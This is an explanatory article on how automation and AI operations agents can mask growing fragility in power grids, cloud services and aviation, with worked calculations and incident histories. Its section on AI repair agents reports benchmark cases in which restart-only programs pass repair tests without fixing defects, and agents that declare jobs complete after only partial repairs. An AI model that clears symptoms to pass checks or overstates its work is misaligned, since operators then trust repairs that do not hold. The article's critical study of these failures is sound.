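# Can AI-run operations hide growing fragility in power grids, cloud services, logistics and trading?

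## What does it mean for automation to hide fragility?

Power grids, cloud services, warehouse networks and markets have small faults all day, and people notice very few of them. A generator trips, a disk fails, a truck doesn't arrive or a price feed sends bad data, and software fixes the problem before anyone complains. Operations automation is software that runs a service and corrects its faults without waiting for a person. On a power grid, for example, a control program adjusts the output of generators every few seconds to keep supply matched to demand. Much of this software follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, but a growing part contains learned models, whose behaviour engineers fit to data.

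Companies automate their operations because automation works, and it usually reduces the number of faults that reach customers. The worry is that a system's daily record can improve while the system becomes more fragile, meaning that a modest disturbance could bring down a large part of it.

### Terms

Masking means correcting the effects of a fault so that neither users nor overseers see it. When one server in a cloud service stops responding, the software sends the request to another. The customer notices at most a slow page, but the faulty server is still there. Reliable services depend on masking, and it does harm only if nobody records and repairs the underlying faults.

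Spare capacity is the resources a system has beyond its present needs and can use when something fails. In a warehouse network, these include empty bays and idle trucks that can take over a flooded depot's orders. People often confuse spare capacity with the safety margin, which is how far the system is from collapse. If a city's voltage would collapse once its supply line carried 300 megawatts more than it does now, the margin is 300 megawatts. A grid can have plenty of idle generators and almost no margin if their power would have to reach the city through that same line.

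A handover is the moment when automation passes a problem it cannot solve to a human operator. For example, when prices move outside a trading program's limits, the program cancels its orders and alerts a trader, who may have a minute to work out what is happening. Tail risk is the probability and size of rare, very large losses. A trading firm that earns a little almost every day but loses everything once in ten years has high tail risk, and its owners can learn very little about that risk from nine good years in a row.

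### The claim and its rival

The claim that automation hides fragility has three parts. The first is that automation often corrects faults by drawing on spare capacity, so each correction may be sound while the reserve shrinks. Managers who see idle equipment and no incidents also have a reason to sell the equipment. The second is that operators who used to handle ten awkward faults a year and now handle one get less practice, and may handle that one worse. The third is that supposedly independent components can share a weakness, such as dependence on the same software library or data feed. As long as the components fail one at a time, automation shifts the work of each failed component to a healthy one, and nobody learns that they would all fail together.

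Any of the three could be true while the other two are false.

The rival claim is that large failures mostly begin as small ones, so a system that corrects more of its small faults has fewer chances to collapse. Automation may also assess more possible futures than people can. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, in the trade magazine POWER, covers a speech in which Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said that the plausible scenarios for a power grid can run into the billions and that grid operators evaluate only a handful. Automation can also add spare capacity. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe and found that using AI to trim heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves. The model covers only one week, but its result is evidence against the first part of the claim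 that automation hides fragility.

Both sides expect fewer visible incidents, so a decline in them cannot settle the dispute. But operators and their regulators often treat it as if it did.

### When fewer incidents mean more collapses

A small calculation makes the disagreement exact. All its numbers are invented (illustrative). Suppose that a system has 1,000 faults a year, that automation fixes some share of them, and that the rest go to human operators, who sometimes fail. Suppose too that each such failure is a collapse. Then

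collapses a year = faults a year × share handed over × operators' failure rate.

If a system has 1,000 faults a year, automation that fixes 99% of them leaves 10 for operators to handle. If operators fail on 2% of those, the system collapses 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. Better automation fixes 99.9% of faults and leaves operators only one a year. If they are out of practice and fail half the time, the system collapses 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. The system then has a tenth as many visible incidents but collapses 2.5 times as often.

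The result depends entirely on the 50%. With one handover a year, other failure rates give other verdicts:

| Operators' failure rate at the remaining handover | Collapses a year | Compared with 0.2 before |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | one tenth |
| 10% | 0.1 | half |
| 20% | 0.2 | the same |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 times |

The break-even point is an operator failure rate of 20%. Below that, the better automation has made the system safer, and much safer if operators have kept their old skill. In general, cutting handovers by some factor improves safety as long as the operators' failure rate rises by less than that factor. The claim about lost practice may therefore be true or false, depending on how much the failure rate rises, which would have to be measured.

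Operators' failure rate can rise without any loss of skill, because automation takes over the easy faults first. Suppose that nine of the ten old handovers were trivial and that the tenth caused every collapse. If better automation removes the nine, equally skilled operators will fail at 20% of the remaining handovers, ten times their old rate, even though the number of collapses hasn't changed. In this example, removing the easy faults can't push the rate above 20%. If it climbs higher, something else has got worse: the operators' skill, the time they have to act, or the condition of the system when the automation hands over control.

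The calculation so far treats the 999 automatic fixes as harmless, but the other two parts of the claim imply that some are not. If one automatic fix in 5,000 ended in a collapse, because the reserve behind it had already been used up or because every backup shared the same defect, that alone would add 0.2 collapses a year, as many as the original system had in total, and operator training could not prevent them.

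### What learned models and agents do in 2026

The arithmetic applies most directly to software that acts on its own. When software only advises, a person still has to deal with each fault and so keeps some practice.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four arrangements. In a fully automated system, no person takes part in routine decisions. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a supervisor can interrupt it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until somebody approves. With a human in command, people set the goals and limits within which the system works. The difference between on the loop and in the loop matters most here, because only a human in the loop has to consider each action before it happens. The scheme sets out where each arrangement would be suitable but does not survey where companies use them.

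Most documented uses of AI on power grids are advisory. ERCOT manages about 90% of the Texas electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools that produce forecasts but do not control generators. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries hold and the other predicts the demand of large flexible consumers, at horizons from two hours to a week. The main forecast averages the results of several models.

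California's grid operator has gone further. Owners of power plants and lines ask it for permission to take equipment out of service, and its staff must check each request against the others. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) sets out a plan for a language-model tool that would flag anomalies in these requests and suggest next steps, with staff making the final decision. At the end of 2025, the operator's chief executive still called the project a pilot (Mainzer, 2025). Khuhro, a senior vice president at the vendor, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system was in production by the time of a 2026 engineering conference, and that it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. His account deserves some caution because of his position. The vendor describes some of its agents (programs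 that pursue a goal through several steps) as autonomous, but they only analyse, monitor and raise alerts on their own, and human reviewers keep final authority.

Khuhro reports that someone at the conference asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel answered partly that people in the loop are a second line of defence against missed signals. That holds only if they keep checking. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the software's work for months has less and less reason to look hard, and if people approve its advice out of habit, the software is close to acting autonomously.

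There is less evidence of AI acting on grid equipment. RAND reports that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and that some large buildings now use software that adjusts heating and cooling by itself. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes early adopters who put AI into the control loop, the part of a plant's software that directly moves physical equipment. It mentions serious discussion and "some early deployments" of agents that make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms. It names no sites, and Robert Lee, who wrote it, runs a company that sells security monitoring for such plants. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy summary, reports that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control. Tools for fast-moving emergencies are still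 being tested. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a US national laboratory's evaluation of AI decision support for storms and attacks.

In cloud services, agents do more on their own. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a DevOps Agent that it presents as an autonomous on-call engineer. When an alarm goes off, the agent starts investigating without a human prompt (InfoQ, 2026). It compares measurements, logs and recent code changes, names a probable cause and, as AWS describes it, recommends a remedy but doesn't apply it. AWS claims that this cuts the time to resolve an incident from hours to minutes. Older software that restarts crashed programs or moves traffic away from dead servers does act without human approval, but it mostly follows rules.

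The recent evidence on logistics and trading is more general. Sharma and Pursiainen point to autonomous vehicles, autonomous ships and delivery robots, which have to steer without human approval for each turn. Trading programs have placed orders without case-by-case approval for decades, but trading firms guard their methods, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of a program is learned from data. Electricity markets are more open. At ERCOT, a rule-based check looks for prices distorted by faulty input data, and the organisation is developing a machine-learning tool to improve on it. Here too, the software finds errors and a market validation team is responsible for them.

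Even regulators lack a full picture of how utilities use AI. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses, and reports that the state's Public Service Commission has ordered utilities to report on their AI systems twice a year (see also Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Connecticut's attorney general knows that utilities use AI, but the extent of that use is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The utilities themselves may not know much more. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most of them "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". If this one person's judgement is roughly right, some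 utilities could not say afterwards which faults their software had masked.

### Rules, learned models and what carries over

Most of the evidence on masking comes from rule-based automation, partly because AI agents that perform actions are too new to have built up a record of rare collapses. In its 2024 workshop report, the Georgetown research centre CSET noted that infrastructure companies have used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, and it listed such agents among the more recent possibilities.

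When an engineer writes a rule such as "if the voltage falls below this value, switch in a capacitor", another engineer can read it and work out, at least in principle, when it will do the wrong thing. Machine learning, in ERCOT's definition, produces systems that learn from experience "without being explicitly programmed", so nobody can find their weak points in the same way. These systems tend to go wrong in situations where they had little training data, such as rare emergencies.

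Some of the older evidence applies to AI with little change. The handover calculation does not depend on how the software fixes a fault, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a thermostat. Likewise, a controller that keeps a reading steady by drawing on spare capacity uses up that capacity whether it follows a rule or a learned model.

The way the software fails carries over less well. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems cope with the kinds of uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggle with cascading failures, where they may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Learned models may also give companies a new shared weakness. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that a flaw in one supplier's model or training data can reach otherwise unconnected organisations, along paths that a map of physical connections would not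 show. Both papers reason from concepts and earlier literature. They make these mechanisms plausible but do not estimate how often such failures cause outages.

Learned models could also reduce masking. ERCOT acknowledges that some problems could go undetected for over six months under its rule-based price check, and reports that in early results the learned replacement diagnoses causes more quickly. A model that has learned what normal data look like might also catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for.

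Simulations have also shown an effect with no close counterpart in the older evidence. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid, increasing the number of grid operators that had AI. Past a certain point, the whole grid began to perform worse. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it could not make sense of those actions or respond well to the swings that followed. The problem came from the mix of operators, so a company that tested only its own software could not have found it. The effect has not yet been tested on a real grid.

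## How can readings stay normal while the safety margin shrinks?

A controller can use up a reserve without anyone noticing. Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at 20°C with a heater that can deliver at most 10 kilowatts (all numbers are illustrative). When it is 0°C outside and the insulation is sound, the house needs 5 kilowatts. If the insulation slowly rots until heat escapes twice as fast, the heater has to run at its full 10 kilowatts, but the thermometer still reads 20°C. If the outside temperature then drops to −10°C, the house needs 15 kilowatts, gets only 10, and cools to 10°C. With sound insulation, it would have needed 7.5 kilowatts and stayed at 20°C.

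The thermostat is a feedback controller, which measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to remove the difference. The better it works, the less a disturbance changes the measured quantity. The disturbance shows up instead in the control effort, which is how hard the controller has to work to hold its target. In the house, the control effort is the heater's output, so the owner could have learned about the insulation months earlier from the fuel bill, but not from the thermometer alone.

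The house cools slowly, but a system can fail more abruptly if it has no stable state left once the controller reaches its limit, which can happen on a power line. Failure is also abrupt if the controller switches itself off, because all of its correction stops at once.

### Normal voltage at the edge of collapse

Suppose that a power station with a constant voltage E feeds a city through one long line. The line has a reactance X, which is a resistance-like property that lowers the voltage of alternating current without turning energy into heat. The city's load has unity power factor, meaning that its current I rises and falls in step with its voltage V, as in an electric heater. The voltage drop along the line, XI, is then a quarter of a cycle out of step with V, so the two combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

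E² = V² + (XI)².

The city receives power P = VI, and therefore

P = V√(E² − V²)/X.

As people switch on more devices, the current rises and the voltage falls. Power rises too, until it peaks at E²/(2X), when V has fallen to E/√2, or about 0.71E. Past the peak, extra current lowers the voltage so much that power falls. If the city's demand exceeds the peak, the voltage collapses. But operators would have warning, because the voltage has to fall by almost 30% first.

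Customers' equipment would not tolerate such a drop, so grid companies connect shunt capacitors near the city to hold the voltage up. Their susceptance B measures how much capacitance is in use. Seen from the city, the line with capacitors acts like a stronger source, of voltage E/(1−BX), behind a larger reactance, X/(1−BX). Putting these values into the earlier results gives

maximum power = E²/(2X(1−BX))

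voltage at maximum power = E/(√2(1−BX)).

With BX = 0.29, the line can deliver 41% more power than before, but its voltage at the point of collapse is now about 1.00E. Operators who see a perfect voltage can't tell from that reading alone whether the line is nearly idle or about to fail.

The table shows a controller adding just enough capacitors to keep V equal to E as the load grows, which requires BX = 1 − √(1 − (PX/E²)²). Loads are in units of E²/X. The last column gives the safety margin with the capacitors already in use.

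| Load | Voltage without capacitors | Voltage with capacitors | BX needed | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00E | 1.00E | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.95E | 1.00E | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.71E, at the edge | 1.00E | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | collapse | 1.00E | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 0.70 | collapse | 1.00E | 0.29 | under 0.001 |

The capacitors let the line serve loads that would otherwise have made it collapse, but with them in place, voltage is no longer a warning sign. The control effort in the fourth column still is, because it rises faster as the line nears its limit.

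Capacitors also make the collapse steeper. Their support falls with the square of the voltage, so a 10% drop in voltage removes 19% of that support when the city needs it most. Real grids are more complicated than this model because they have many lines, and some have fast electronic devices that can hold the voltage beyond the last row until they reach their limits.

Automatic tap changers add to the effect by adjusting a transformer's ratio of windings to keep customers' voltage steady when the transmission line's voltage varies. If customers' voltage falls by 5%, an electric heater draws about 10% less power, which relieves the line. The tap changer removes that relief when it steps up to restore customers' voltage. The line then carries more current, its voltage falls further, and the tap changer steps again. Customers' voltage readings stay normal until the device reaches its last tap,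 or until the line passes its point of maximum power delivery and each further step lowers the voltage it should raise.

### Autopilots that hid a loss of control

Researchers who study how people work with machines call this pattern decompensation. *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, describes a system that at first compensates for a growing disturbance and looks healthy, then exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. Its examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management, so people as well as software can do the compensating. Woods (2019) makes a broader claim, which he calls the Law of Fluency, that skilled adaptation hides how difficult the demands were.

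Flight recorders have captured this pattern second by second. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The three remaining engines pushed the aircraft to the right. The autopilot had no control over the rudder, so it could resist only by banking left with the control surfaces on the wings, turning the pilots' control wheel as it did so.

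According to the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, the control wheel was at about 7° left before the engine flamed out completely. Within half a minute of the flameout it had moved to about 20°, and after a minute it reached 22.9°, the most the autopilot could apply. The aircraft's bank angle stayed near 3° throughout that minute.

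Then the aircraft began to roll right. Fifteen seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, the wings were level, and 35 seconds after that, the right wing was 23° down. The captain, who was watching the falling airspeed, disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster. By then the right wing was 64° down. The aircraft fell more than 31,000 feet before he regained control, and two people were seriously injured.

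The crew knew that the engine had failed but missed how much correction it took to keep the aircraft level. The NTSB named the captain's distraction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It also judged that the crew had ample time, since more than three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. But for much of that time, the crew had little reason to act based on the bank angle.

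In that accident the captain disconnected the autopilot himself, but on Comair flight 3272, a turboprop approaching Detroit in January 1997, it disconnected without warning. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) concludes that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably built up on the wings, perhaps too thin for the pilots to see. During a left turn, the aircraft began to roll further left than the autopilot had commanded. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right for about 14 seconds to oppose the roll. When the bank passed 45°, the autopilot shut off as designed, which removed the correction. The aircraft rolled almost upside down before the pilots had their hands on the controls, and all 29 people on board died.

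According to the NTSB, pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel and responded in time. It compared the accident with an incident on Westair flight 7233, in which the crew of the same type of aircraft felt a shudder, disconnected the autopilot themselves and recovered after losing 600 feet. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the Westair crew had also switched on the equipment that breaks ice off the wings. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the accident as inadequate standards and procedures for flight in ice at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, rather than the autopilot.

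### What Bode's integral proves

Feedback has a cost even when a controller is nowhere near its limit, and for one class of controllers there is an exact formula for it. Engineers define the sensitivity S as the effect that a disturbance has with the controller running, divided by the effect it would have without the controller. If S is 0.1, the controller removes nine tenths of the disturbance. S depends on the frequency ω, because a controller may handle slow disturbances well and fast ones badly. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, derived the result that engineers now write as

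∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Since the total is zero, suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth over a band one unit wide. That contributes ln 0.1, or −2.3, to the total. The controller could offset this by amplifying disturbances by 26% over a band ten units wide. Over a band only two units wide, it would have to more than triple them. The result holds for linear loops that are stable both with and without feedback and whose response to fast signals dies away quickly enough. If the process is unstable without feedback, the total is positive, so the same suppression requires more amplification elsewhere.

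Good controllers usually have a very small S at low frequencies, so a slow trend, such as rotting insulation or a growing city, hardly appears in the reading.

Bode's integral describes a trade-off between slow and fast disturbances, whereas the worry about hidden fragility concerns small and large ones. It assumes a linear loop, in which doubling a disturbance exactly doubles its effect, however large the disturbance, so it cannot describe the collapse of a power line or a saturated autopilot. Organisations and markets are even further from its assumptions. Traders change strategy halfway through a crisis, managers buy spare capacity, and both can act on forecasts before a disturbance arrives. Woods also draws on the idea that systems can be robust to the disturbances they were designed for and fragile to unexpected ones. That may well be true of many companies, but Bode's integral doesn't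 prove it. The integral is only an analogy when applied to a company or a market, and a claim that suppressing small losses there causes large ones needs its own evidence.

### Displaying the effort

This kind of masking is avoidable because the controller's effort can be measured. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed cases like China Airlines on missing feedback to the crew rather than on automation itself. In one of his examples, a three-engine airliner was losing fuel from one wing while its autopilot quietly corrected the imbalance. The second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading, which led the captain to look around the cockpit. He saw that the control wheel had turned to the right, and the crew found the leak.

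Norman asks readers to imagine a first officer flying by hand instead, who would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". An autopilot could give the same report. People can evidently miss a silent failure in a colleague as well as in a machine. Norman cites a 1979 commuter crash, with no automation at fault, in which the first officer failed to notice that the captain had become incapacitated. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

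His examples also show that a display alone may not be enough. The wheel turned in plain sight on the China Airlines flight, but the captain did not regularly check it. An earlier FAA paper acknowledged that neither certification standards nor official guidance dealt in detail with autopilots that use up their control authority unnoticed. Later guidance does. As the Department of Transportation (2013) quotes it, crews should get an alert, normally a caution or warning, in conditions that could make manual control exceptionally hard after the autopilot disengages, such as an aircraft badly out of trim. The next edition, FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), describes itself as "an acceptable means" of complying with the rules, so the guidance is not a strict requirement.

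After the Comair crash, the NTSB proposed a simpler measure, which was to have airline turboprop pilots fly by hand whenever they activated anti-ice systems, according to AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009). Flying by hand restores the feel of the controls but gives the crew more work in bad weather. Norman warned that alarms cause problems too, because instruments that each sound a buzzer at a single threshold produce too many unreliable warnings. He wanted continual feedback in a more natural form, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it.

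On the power line, the remedy is to display the number of capacitors in use beside the voltage. Operators can then tell the first row of the table from the last, and an alarm can sound while some margin remains. A remedy is harder to specify for a learned model that adjusts hundreds of devices at once, because no single wheel position or capacitor count shows how much it is correcting. Its engineers would have to define a measure of that correction and check that it rises as the margin shrinks.

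## How do partial failures go unnoticed in self-repairing cloud systems?

The controllers in the last section at least measured the quantity they were correcting. Software that repairs cloud services often has less information. In the usual design, each server sends a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds to show that it is running. A program called a failure detector tracks these messages and reports the server as dead if several in a row fail to arrive. Other software then restarts the server or moves its work to a healthy one.

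This design assumes that a component either works correctly or has stopped, which is called the fail-stop assumption. A server that loses power fits this assumption, but one that takes ten seconds to open a file does not, because its heartbeats can still arrive on time while its users wait.

In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied partial failures at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They write that these failures lie behind most cloud incidents, though this is a judgement from experience and they give no count to support it. They describe several incidents in enough detail to show how the repair software went wrong.

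### Two views of one system

Huang and colleagues define a gray failure by comparing two measurements of a system's health. The first comes from an observer inside the system, and a reactor starts repairs when the observer reports a fault. The second comes from the applications that use the system, which can be programs, people or other cloud systems, and which can measure how well it serves them. A gray failure occurs when at least one application's measurements indicate that the system is unhealthy while the observer's indicate that it is healthy, a disagreement the researchers call differential observability.

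| | Application finds the system healthy | Application finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Observer finds it healthy | No visible failure, though a minor fault may exist | Gray failure: users suffer and no repair starts |
| Observer finds it unhealthy | Early detection (or a false alarm): repair can start before users suffer | Detected failure, such as a crash: repair starts |

A single fault can pass through different cases in the table over time. A program with a memory leak keeps claiming memory without releasing it. At first there is plenty left, so neither the program's users nor the observer detects a problem. As memory runs short, the program slows down and its users notice, but it keeps sending heartbeats, so the observer doesn't report a failure until the program crashes. The automatic restart frees the memory and the service looks repaired, but the leak is still in the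 code.

A monitor that tracks the right metric can still miss a gray failure if it averages that metric across customers. AWS's *Gray failures*, a guide that the company now keeps for historical reference, gives the example of a service with three customers, whose requests take 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds on average. The overall average is 53, and repair starts if it passes 60. If the first customer's requests slow to 70 milliseconds, a 40% increase, the overall average stays just under 60 and no repair starts. An average over more customers can hide a larger slowdown. In an illustrative case with a hundred equally busy customers at 53 milliseconds, one of them could slow to 750 milliseconds without triggering a repair.

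### The Azure incidents

Data centres connect their servers through several core switches so that traffic can go around a switch that crashes. But a switch can also drop packets at random while it keeps running. Routing software usually doesn't send traffic around such a switch, because it still registers the switch as working.

More switches can then mean worse service. To answer one query, a front-end server may have to send messages to many back-end servers and wait for almost all of them to reply. The number of messages, m, is the fan-out. If each message crosses one of n core switches at random, the chance that at least one of them crosses a particular switch is

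1 − ((n−1)/n)^m.

If each message is routed at random through one of four switches, the chance that a query crosses a particular bad switch is 25% with one message, 94% with ten and 99.7% with twenty. One bad switch can therefore delay nearly every query that sends many messages.

Suppose, for illustration, that each switch has a 1% chance of being bad at any moment and each query sends 100 messages. A query then has about a 4% chance of crossing a bad switch if there are four switches, and about 15% if there are sixteen. A query that sends only one message has a 1% chance in both cases. Extra switches still protect against crashes, so the best number of switches depends on which kind of failure is more common and on what the applications do. The calculation overstates the harm from a switch that drops very few packets, since many messages would cross it safely.

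Another group of incidents involved virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. A fault such as a driver bug gave some of them severe network problems. Their heartbeats went first to a program on the same physical server, which forwarded them over its own working connection. Azure's compute manager therefore kept receiving heartbeats from machines that had trouble reaching anything else, and no repair started until a user reported the problem. In one incident, the machine's own traffic counters had dropped soon after Azure moved it to a different server, but the manager recorded it as down only when the user rebooted it.

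Automatic repair caused much of the damage in a failure of Azure's storage service. One data server was badly short of capacity, but a bug in how it reported its resources kept the storage manager from detecting this, so the manager kept sending it data until it crashed. The server restarted with the same shortage, received more data and crashed again. Eventually, a failure detector classified it as beyond repair and took it out of service. This reduced the system's total storage and, together with a flaw in how the system copied data, put more pressure on the remaining servers. More of them ran short of capacity, crashed repeatedly and were taken out of service, until the failure spread through the system.

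Each restart had made the server look healthy again. But customers' virtual machines reach their disks over the network, and Azure's compute service recorded a rise in disk errors before the storage service detected anything. If Azure had compared data from the two services, engineers might have had time to prevent the collapse.

People can also misread such evidence. When a storage fault causes a virtual machine to lose its disk, the machine crashes, and the compute service's failure detector may attribute the crash to that service. Huang and colleagues report that teams blamed one another for such incidents because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

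### Failed parts that nobody replaces

Some protocols let a service give correct results even if almost a third of its machines misbehave in arbitrary ways, without anyone having to identify the bad machines. Huang and colleagues argue that gray failure can still be a problem, because bad machines that go undetected may not be replaced, and their number can grow until it exceeds what the protocol can tolerate.

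The size of this effect depends on how long failed parts stay in place. Suppose that a service keeps five replicas (copies) of its data and needs three of them, and that each working replica has a 2% chance of failing in any month (illustrative). If staff find and replace failed replicas every month, the service goes down only if at least three fail in the same month. The chance of that is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

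which comes to about 0.2% over two years. If the software masks the failures and nobody ever replaces a replica, each one has a 1 − 0.98²⁴ = 38% chance of failing within the two years. The chance of losing at least three is then 29%.

| How often staff replace failed replicas | Chance of losing three within two years |
|---|---|
| Every month | 0.2% |
| Every three months | 1.5% |
| Every six months | 4.9% |
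| Every year | 14% |
| Never | 29% |

Users see no faults in any row until the third replica fails. Of the unrepaired services still running after two years, almost half have only three replicas left. Those with three have a 5.9% chance of going down in the next month, compared with 0.008% for a service with all five. The calculation assumes that replicas fail independently. A cause that disabled several at once would matter most in the first row, where the calculated risk is smallest.

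Staff can easily count the replicas that have stopped, but a slow or faulty one may still pass as working.

### Hardware that is slow or wrong

*Ambulance* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant protocols, lists several ways hardware slows down without stopping. Vibration can slow a disk, a loose connection can slow a memory card, and firmware bugs can make a network card drop packets. Software stalls too, and on Sui, a blockchain in commercial use, slow data synchronisation has caused slowdowns of up to five seconds. A failure detector that waits ten seconds before reporting a machine dead would miss all of these problems.

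Some chips run at full speed but give wrong answers without crashing or showing an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 of every million processors and AI chips in Google's data centres do this because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms. These are lower bounds because Google's tests don't find every bad chip. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that Meta and Alibaba have reported the problem too.

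Google tested processors it already knew to be defective and found a median rate of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks for each chip. For illustration, a fleet of a million chips with 1,000 bad ones would produce about 20 wrong results a day at that rate, any of which could end up in a customer's data or a security key.

At first, neither the monitoring system nor the applications notice silent corruption. It becomes a gray failure, which applications notice but monitoring misses, only if an application checks its results. Of the defective machines Google found on one widely used server platform, it caught 12% before they started work. It found another 29% by testing machines already in service, 49% with software that looks for suspicious patterns of events, and the remaining 10% through checks that engineers had built into critical services.

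Google removes defective chips promptly but sends fewer than a tenth of them back for detailed analysis, because a full diagnosis is slow and expensive. The manufacturer can't reproduce the fault in 36% of the chips it gets back. Replacing the chip protects the service, but without a diagnosis, the manufacturer can't improve the test the chip passed.

### Do AI agents fix causes or clear symptoms?

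An AI agent could reduce masking if it found the cause of each fault. But it could also mask faults as an automatic restart does, while giving a more convincing explanation for them.

Company reports on AI operations agents are encouraging but inconclusive, because their headline figures measure speed and accuracy and leave out how often a repaired fault came back. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, found four such agents in production use. One of them, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find root causes by 25.8%. Another cut diagnosis time by 77.3%. The survey warns that every such report comes from the operator that built the agent.

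Benchmarks can test whether a repair removed the underlying fault because their designers plant the faults. Earlier benchmarks often checked only the symptoms. ITBench, for example, counts an incident as resolved when its alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) reports that a program that keeps restarting components can pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect, citing *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025). The agent introduced in *STRATUS* repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on ITBench and a similar benchmark, AIOpsLab. That may be real progress, but a cleared alert is weak evidence that an agent has removed the cause.

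Clark and colleagues built a stricter test of 90 problems, each solved only if the planted fault is gone and the system has recovered. Agents running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 40% to 79% of attempts. After a wrong diagnosis, they still repaired the system 22% to 62% of the time. Some corrected their first idea as they worked, while others recognized a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy. An engineer who later relied on the original diagnosis would look for the weakness in the wrong place.

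The agents did worst on faults deep in the system. In one problem, a server intermittently failed to read from its disk. Two of the agents attempted it three times each, blamed the application's error handling every time and never examined the disk.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a sound repair either. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave language models the records of 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop. The strongest models named the faulty service in 91% to nearly 100% of cases. But even when models with access to retrieved reference material had identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62% of their proposed repairs were invalid. One invalid repair is to restart a service that can't look up the network addresses of other services, which doesn't fix the lookup. The failure rate is partly due to strict marking,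 which required a repair to include details such as which setting to change. A simple rule that was given the correct diagnosis every time produced valid repairs in only 60% of cases.

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, tested whether repairs last. They gave newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an hour to fix each of 20 broken systems. Afterwards they kept user traffic running and either restarted the affected service or set off the fault's trigger again. The best model passed about six trials in ten. In 782 of the 3,000 trials, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive the restart or the next trigger. In 595 trials on systems with several faults, agents carried out only part of the solution, and in 549 of those they declared the job complete.

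In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues rigged a database so that its fault came back about once a second, so no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem. Each time, it had tested the database successfully just before the fault returned. Without this rigging, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. Its reports were honest, but it had checked too briefly to tell whether a repair would last.

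Human engineers also clear symptoms and move on, so automated repair should be compared with theirs. Fu and colleagues cite one such comparison, DBA-Bench (2026), in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in live databases and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. This comparison covers only databases.

### Narrowing the gap between monitor and user

Huang and colleagues recommend that observers measure much more than heartbeats. Traffic counters inside the isolated virtual machines would have exposed that fault early. But a cloud provider can't track what every customer's application needs, so some differences will remain between what observers detect and what applications experience.

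The provider can estimate what customers experience by sending probes, test messages that measure delays between servers. A probe helps only if it takes the same path as real traffic. Azure's heartbeats did not detect the network fault because they took a different path. Frequent probes also add load to a system that may already be degraded.

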